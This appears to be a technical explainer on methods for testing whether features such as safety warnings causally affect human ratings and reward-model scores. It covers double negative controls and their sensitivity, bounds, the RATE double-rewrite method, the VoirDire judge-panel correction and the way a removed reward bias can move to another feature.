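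Cobzaru and colleagues write that such cases place no constraint on the observed data. This isn't quite right for the infinite case, where Z and W are unassociated among units with the same treatment, which the first stage would show. But the first stage may not give this warning in a large log. With an error covariance of −0.4, the F-statistic for Z would be about 4.5 with 1,000 responses, below the usual threshold of 10, but about 45 with 10,000.

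The correction can also remove one of two biases that had been canceling. Suppose the unlogged update lowers ratings by 2 instead of raising them by 1. The naive slope then equals the true effect, 0.5, because the biases from U and V cancel. The correction removes only the bias from U and gives −0.5. Cobzaru and colleagues found a similar reversal when they plotted the two biases. Which estimate was better depended on whether the confounders affected the outcome in the same direction.

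Violations bias the corrected estimate more when the proxies are weak. If the filter depends on U with a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 1, the visible filter score (0.4Z added to Y) lowers the corrected estimate by 2.0 instead of 0.4. The corrected estimate is then −1.5, while the naive slope is 1.54.

Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, derived a formula for the bias that invalid proxies cause. A direct link between Z and Y biases the estimate whether or not U affects Y. The bias from an invalid W is proportional to U's effect on Y, so the method is least reliable when confounding is strongest.

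One study used data on Communist Poland to compare how sensitive the two-proxy method and ordinary adjustment are to violated assumptions. The question was whether more secret police agents in a municipality reduced individual protest, measured indirectly by refusals to work on Saturdays. The two proxies were the number of local priests secretly working with the police (Z) and whether Russia had once occupied the area (W). The estimated effect, in standard deviations, was −0.30 with ordinary adjustment and −0.63 with the two proxies.

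Huang and McCartan calculated a robustness value for each estimate. If a violation, measured as a share of variance explained, is smaller than this value, the resulting bias can't account for the whole estimate. The value was 0.331 for ordinary adjustment and 0.011 for the proxies. For comparison, they calculated how large a violation would result from omitting a confounder as strong as one of the recorded covariates, such as wealth or the number of schools. These benchmarks were about 0.09 to 0.10, eight or nine times the proxies' robustness value, although their uncertainty was as large as the benchmarks themselves. Huang and McCartan caution that a low robustness value doesn't prove that the proxy estimate is more biased. It does mean that the case for the estimate depends on the proxies being nearly perfect.

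Penning de Vries and Groenwold tested the two-control formula on yes-or-no variables in three scenarios. In the first, the hidden confounder had more categories than the proxies. In the second, the treatment affected the control outcome, and in the third, the control exposure affected the main outcome. They varied one coefficient in each scenario from −4 to 4 on the log-odds scale. In some settings, the formula was considerably more biased than a plain comparison of treated and untreated units. They don't claim that their settings are typical, and the ends of the range are extreme, since a coefficient of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55. They conclude that routine use of negative controls may not strengthen the evidence unless researchers can rule out violations or know how much those violations would distort the result.

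Huang and McCartan point out that each estimate has the smaller bias when the true effect lies on its side of the midpoint between the two. If the naive estimate is 1.5 and the corrected one is 0.5, the midpoint is 1.0, so the company should prefer the naive estimate only if it believes the true effect is above 1.0.

### Varying the assumptions

An analyst can't estimate the size of a violation from the data, but can assume a range of sizes and recalculate the effect for each. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen did this when they allowed smoking in pregnancy to affect the child's BMI. In the lenient-rater example, if each unit of warnings changes W by c, the true effect is −0.1 + 2c, which gives the correct 0.5 when c = 0.3. If the company knows only that c is between 0 and 0.4, the effect is between −0.1 and 0.7, so this weaker assumption leaves the sign of the effect unknown.

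Similar calculations are possible for the other violations. Suppose the company has reported a corrected effect of 0.5 from the running example but doesn't know whether the proxies are valid. The table shows what the true effect would be under each violation, and how large the violation must be for the true effect to be zero.

| Possible violation | True effect | Effect is zero when |
| --- | --- | --- |
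| Each unit of warnings changes W by c | 0.5 + 2c | c = −0.25 |
| Each unit of the filter's score changes Y by e | 0.5 + e | e = −0.5 |
| The errors in W and Z have covariance k | (0.5 − 3k) / (1 − 2k) | k = 1/6 |
| An untracked confounder adds a bias of p | 0.5 − p | p = 0.5 |

The third row is the most worrying for AI proxies. The covariance between Z and W is 1 in this example, so the whole effect could be spurious if only a sixth of that covariance came from a shared error.

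Coefficients like these can be hard to discuss with someone who doesn't work with regressions. In *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, Duarte (2026) instead measures sensitivity by the proportion of units that could violate an assumption before the sign of the effect becomes uncertain. The company might ask what percentage of ratings the filter's score could have changed before that happens. The method turns the assumptions and data into an optimization problem and finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with them. It is designed for variables with a limited number of categories. The paper's new results concern instrumental variables and ordinary adjustment, so the company would first have to express the proxy assumptions in the same form.

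### Bounds from two invalid proxies

Ghassami and colleagues derived bounds that still hold if the treatment affects W and Z affects Y, which would cover both the lenient rater and the visible filter score. The two proxies must still be independent of each other given U, A and X, so a shared error rules the method out. Without covariates, the average outcome that units with the other treatment would have had under treatment a lies between the smallest and largest values of

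E[Y | A = a] × P(w, z | a) / [P(w | a) × P(z | a)]

over all combinations of w and z, cut off at the lowest and highest possible outcomes. The fraction measures how much more often two proxy values occur together than they would if they were unrelated. If U didn't exist, it would always be 1 and the bounds would meet.

In the binary log from the section on identification, the reference answer passed 62% of the time when the response had no warnings, but 35% of the time when the filter also reported high risk. The smallest ratio is 0.35/0.62 = 0.56, and the largest is 0.65/0.38 = 1.71. After we average in the responses that really had no warnings, the pass rate without warnings is between 56% and 86%, and the true rate is 60%.

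The same calculation for responses with warnings gives 45% to 61%, which excludes the true rate of 65%. The bounds require nonnegative bridge functions on both sides, but in this log the treatment-side bridge for responses with warnings would have to equal −1 when the filter reports high risk. Bounds are weaker claims than a single estimate, but they have their own assumptions, which an analyst who doubts the proxies may have no reliable way to check.

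### Using many proxies when some are invalid

The method in *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* applies when the analyst has several candidates for Z and doubts some of them. The analyst assumes that at least γ of the K candidates are valid, without specifying which (γ here is a count, not the effect of U on Y). The valid candidates needn't be a majority. For example, the company might have four filters and assume that at least two never influence the raters.

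If analysts knew which candidates were invalid, they could add them to the measured covariates. Because the method has to work without that knowledge, it uses combinations of the treatment and the candidates that average zero given the remaining candidates, whichever γ candidates are valid. A direct effect of an invalid candidate on the rating can then drop out of the calculation.

The analyst can repeat the estimate with different values of γ. As long as γ is no larger than the true number of valid candidates, the estimates should agree except for sampling error, so a sudden change as γ rises suggests that γ now exceeds that number. Stable estimates are weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because all the candidates could share a problem.

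However, W must be valid. The paper argues that valid control outcomes are often easier to find, because a treatment can't affect an outcome measured before it. The company could rule out the lenient-rater problem by collecting the reference ratings before the assistant responds. This would not help if all four filters shared errors with the reference rating, since none of them would then be valid. If W's validity is in doubt, the paper suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of control outcomes.

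### What to report

A reader can't judge a corrected estimate from the number and its confidence interval. The analyst should also report:

- The causal graph, with the operational fact behind every missing arrow. "The rating screen hides the filter's score" is something a reader can ask the company to prove.
- The naive estimate, the corrected estimate and the gap between them, each with an interval, along with the strength of Z in the first stage.
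- The variances and covariances of A, Y, W and Z after adjustment for X. In a linear analysis, a skeptical reader can use these ten numbers to recalculate the effect under any of the violations above.
- Every proxy pair the analyst tried, including those dropped, and which pairs have a model, a rater or a source text in common.
- The smallest violation of each kind that would change the decision, with a reason to think that the real violation is smaller.

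The last item deserves the most space, and its threshold should be the effect size at which the decision would change. If the company would add warnings only when they raise ratings by at least 0.2, the reported effect of 0.5 only has to fall below 0.2 to change the decision. An error covariance of about 0.12 between the proxies would be enough.

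## When an experiment answers the question better

An error covariance of 0.12 between two proxies is hard to rule out by argument, but the company may not need to rule it out. Unlike researchers studying air pollution, it can run an experiment in which it adds a warning to a response and pays someone to rate the response again.

| Method | Question it answers | Main assumption | Cost and access |
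| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite responses and rescore them | Does the feature change this reward model's or AI judge's score? | Other changes made in rewriting cancel out | Cheap; needs the text and a model to score it |
| Randomize what raters see | Does the feature change human ratings? | The new raters and responses resemble those of interest | A fee for each rating; needs the text and suitable raters |
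| Retrain on changed data | Does a feature of the data change the trained model? | Nothing else differs between training runs | Expensive, with few units; needs the data and computing power |
| Double negative controls | Did the feature change the ratings in an existing log? | Both proxies are valid | Cheap if the log already has A, Y, W and Z |

Experiments on the reward model and on the raters can give different answers that are both correct. Suppose raters like warnings, but plainly hazardous requests lead to both warnings and low ratings. A reward model trained on a log of these ratings may learn to give responses with warnings lower scores. The experiments would then find that warnings lower the reward model's scores but raise the raters' ratings. Running both is the most direct way to find out whether confounding in the log has affected the reward model.

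### Rewriting a response twice

The easiest experiment is to have a language model add or remove a feature, then compare the reward model's scores before and after. But rewriting usually changes more than the feature. A language model told to remove a warning and change nothing else may also fix typos, which may affect the score too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. Their method, which dates from 2024, starts with responses labeled as having the feature or not:

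1. Have a language model rewrite each response to reverse the feature, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. Have it rewrite the result to restore the feature.
3. Score both rewrites and ignore the original's score.
4. Subtract the score of the rewrite without the feature from the score of the rewrite with it, and average over all responses.

In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel, a feature that should not affect a reward model's scores. One misspelled review starting with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed that word but also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests it has no effect.

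The same thing can happen with warnings. Suppose the company's reward model adds 0.5 points for a warning and 0.4 for tidier prose, and any rewrite also tidies the prose. Rewriting a response to add a warning then raises its score by 0.9, while rewriting one to remove a warning lowers its score by only 0.1. RATE gives 0.5 in both cases because it compares two rewritten texts, which are both tidy.

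Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's average is unbiased under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature. They must also change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

The first condition would fail if removing warnings also removed a useful step worth 0.3 points. For responses that started without warnings, RATE would then give 0.8 instead of 0.5. Some evidence suggests that removing features is harder than adding them. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI judge gave simple rewrites an average quality of 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. A more guided rewriting method narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.60 and 9.32.

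As Reber and colleagues put typos in more of the words, the estimates from the naive comparison and the single rewrite fell further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, using sets of reviews in which length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. The naive estimate changed sharply as the correlation grew, while RATE's again stayed near zero. The true effect was presumably about zero in both tests, so the tests are better evidence that RATE avoids false effects than that it measures real ones accurately.

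The naive comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did on several leading reward models. NCSOFT had built one of these models to correct biases in another, including a bias toward length. RATE's estimates suggest that the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and that the newer model may have started to penalize complexity. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

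Other researchers have since used or modified the approach. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used RATE to create its rewritten pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Fine-tuning reward models on extra pairs that labeled the exaggerated response as worse then reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. *BiasReducer* (2026) subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite for some features, such as verbosity, and separately models the changes that different rewrites have in common.

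### Checking the rewrites

Even an experiment that edits only a few words can mislead, because almost any change in wording can affect a language model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased a sentence instead. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of medical advice this way, only 5 of 120 tests were still significant.

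These percentages count changes in either direction, so they can miss a consistent shift. In a test with short biographies, changing the subject's gender to female lowered one model's log-odds of answering "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 0.5, but changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The company wants the average signed change in the rating, so random changes caused by wording mostly make its estimate less precise. A change that every rewrite causes would bias the estimate unless RATE or a matched paraphrase removed it.

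Letting AI judges check whether a rewrite kept the meaning is risky. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one change to the meaning of each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly". Four judges wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when another model had also reworded the rest of the passage. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 changes when the rest was left alone and 60 of 77 when it was reworded. With a short checklist of what to compare, it approved only 1 of 78 changes in reworded passages, but Kaliutau did not test whether the checklist also makes judges reject good paraphrases. The company should have people compare at least a sample of rewrites with the originals.

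### Counterfactual tests of length bias

Developers can also train on rewritten responses. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate about 474,000 variants with the same content but a different length, and 471,000 with the same length but different content.

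One experiment tested for length bias by replacing one response in a pair with variants that had the same content but different lengths. It flagged the pair if more than half of its variants reversed a reward model's choice. This happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%).

Because every pair in the sample had a longer preferred response, that figure isn't the rate of length bias in preference data generally. It may also include a lot of noise. A model that chose at random would reverse about half of its choices, so the figure needs a baseline, such as the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues recommend.

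Kim and colleagues then retrained reward models on 412,286 examples drawn from the flagged pairs. On comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response, accuracy rose from 24.9% for the original reward model to 49.3% for the best retrained version. Since guessing would score 50%, retraining seems to have removed the preference for length without making the model good at recognizing quality in these pairs.

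The language models trained with these reward models provide better evidence. Their length-adjusted win rate against a reference model was 37.2% with the retrained reward model and 19.0% with the original. Responses were also shorter with the retrained reward model, with an average length of 1,118 instead of 2,048.

### Measuring what moves a panel of judges

*VoirDire* uses controlled edits to correct the combined score of several AI judges. In a simplified version of its model, the judges' scores for a response form a vector

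x = uq + vc,

where q is the response's quality and c is a surface factor such as formatting. The vectors u and v hold each judge's sensitivity to the two. If q and c are independent standard normal variables, and u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, rotating u and v together doesn't change the distribution of x. No number of scores can therefore reveal which direction is quality. But if an edit changes c and leaves q alone, the scores change only along v.

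The method applies edits such as added markup, tighter wording or a swapped order of answers, and records how much each judge's score changes. For every pair of judges, it multiplies the two changes and averages the products, which form a matrix. The matrix shows which combinations of judges' scores respond most to the edits. The method shrinks those combinations, then chooses weights that make the combined score vary between responses but not between a response and its edited version.

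VoirDire was tested on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models. Compared with the best existing method for each dataset, it reduced error by 7.4% on average and by at most 26.8% (from 0.694 to 0.508 on Yelp reviews). It raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average and by at most 5.3 (from 60.5% to 65.8% on RewardBench 2). On CivilComments, a dataset about toxic comments and probably the closest to a safety signal, VoirDire scored 73.9%, slightly below the 74.7% for CARE, which uses no edits.

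This approach doesn't need many edits, since eight edited pairs for each kind of edit gave most of the gain on numerical scores. However, the analyst has to decide which features are irrelevant to quality. If warnings protect users, correcting the panel to ignore warnings would make the score worse. The edits also can't show whether old human ratings were confounded, because the edits only measure how the judges respond now.

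### A removed bias can move elsewhere

A developer who has removed a bias from a reward model usually tests the new scores on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves that such tests can't show whether the correction will work in training. Training a language model with the corrected reward changes the responses it writes, and the new responses may have a different bias.

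Their argument depends on the model that training starts from. The training they study rewards high scores but penalizes moving far from the starting model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. The same reward can therefore produce different behavior from different starting models.

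For example, let β = 1, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's length and expressed confidence, with one point per unit of length. In the starting model's responses, let length and confidence be jointly normal, with a variance of 1 for length and a covariance of c between them. If the developer removes the reward for length, the trained model's responses become shorter by 1 on average, and their average confidence falls by c. If longer answers hedge more, c might be −0.5, and average confidence would rise by 0.5. With another starting model, c might be positive, and average confidence would fall. The developer's scores on a fixed set of audit responses would be the same in both cases.

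Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which every measure on the audit distribution is identical, even measures that use the true reward. Depending on the starting model, the same correction can:

- raise the true reward with no side effect;
- raise it while also shifting another irrelevant feature;
- shift another such feature without raising the true reward;
- lower the true reward with no such shift.

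They also found this kind of substitution in practice when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so we can't infer from it how common such large losses are.

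A published length correction, re-tested on five reward models, lowered the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses. But among responses to the same prompt on one benchmark, four of the models now gave higher rewards to shorter ones, and for three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias surveyed in the same study reported enough evidence to show that the bias had not moved elsewhere.

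This limits what any audit of logged data can justify. Even a valid double negative control analysis couldn't show that a model trained on corrected ratings would be safer. RATE has the same limit when it uses a fixed set of responses. The reward model is identical in all four constructed cases, so RATE would give the same result in each.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing responses from the models trained before and after the correction. The developer must measure the true reward, or a good substitute, and every other irrelevant feature that might shift. The developer can sometimes skip the full training run and instead sample several responses from a model, keep the one with the highest reward, and see how the selected responses change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying at least two starting models and tracking length,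 confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), but the bias could still move to a feature that nobody measured.

### Choosing a method

Some questions remain out of reach of experiments. Retraining is too expensive to repeat many times, and a comparison with four runs per setting can miss modest effects. No one can randomize what raters saw two years ago, and today's raters may follow different guidelines. The following procedure reserves double negative controls for such cases:

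1. If the question concerns a reward model or AI judge that is still available, rewrite responses twice and rescore them.
2. If it concerns human ratings and suitable raters are available, randomly vary the feature in what they see.
3. If it concerns a model that future training will produce, run a short training test or select high-reward responses, then measure the new outputs.
4. If none of these is possible, use double negative controls, provided that an operational fact supports each missing arrow, W and Z come from separate sources, and Z predicts W strongly. Sensitivity analysis should also show that plausible violations wouldn't change the decision.
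5. If the proxies don't meet those conditions, report the naive association and a range for its possible bias, without claiming to have measured an effect.

Historical preference data can meet the fourth condition if the original raters are no longer available but the log includes good proxies. An outside audit can also meet it if the auditor receives scores and covariates but can't run the model or read the responses. The auditor would still need evidence from the company for each arrow missing from the causal diagram.

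The company can check the result with a small randomized sample if it still has similar requests and raters. It could draw 200 requests at random, prepare two versions of each response that differ by one unit of warnings, and have different raters score the two versions. In the linear example from the previous sections, hazard affects both versions equally and cancels out of the difference, which leaves only the noise in the two ratings. The standard error of the average difference is then √(2/200) = 0.10, the same as for the corrected estimate from 1,000 logged responses.

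In this example, 400 new ratings give as precise an estimate as the log does, without needing proxies. The log is still useful if it is much larger, or if it covers periods and kinds of request that the company can't reproduce.

The company can test whether the two estimates differ. With 1,000 logged responses and 200 pairs, a test at the 5% level would detect the bias from the visible filter score about 60% of the time, and each of the other three failures in the previous section's example more than 90% of the time. If the estimates differ, the company should check whether warnings in the log came with other changes, such as omitted steps, that the paired versions held fixed. An auditor who can't run the model could choose the 200 requests and ask the company to do the experiment.
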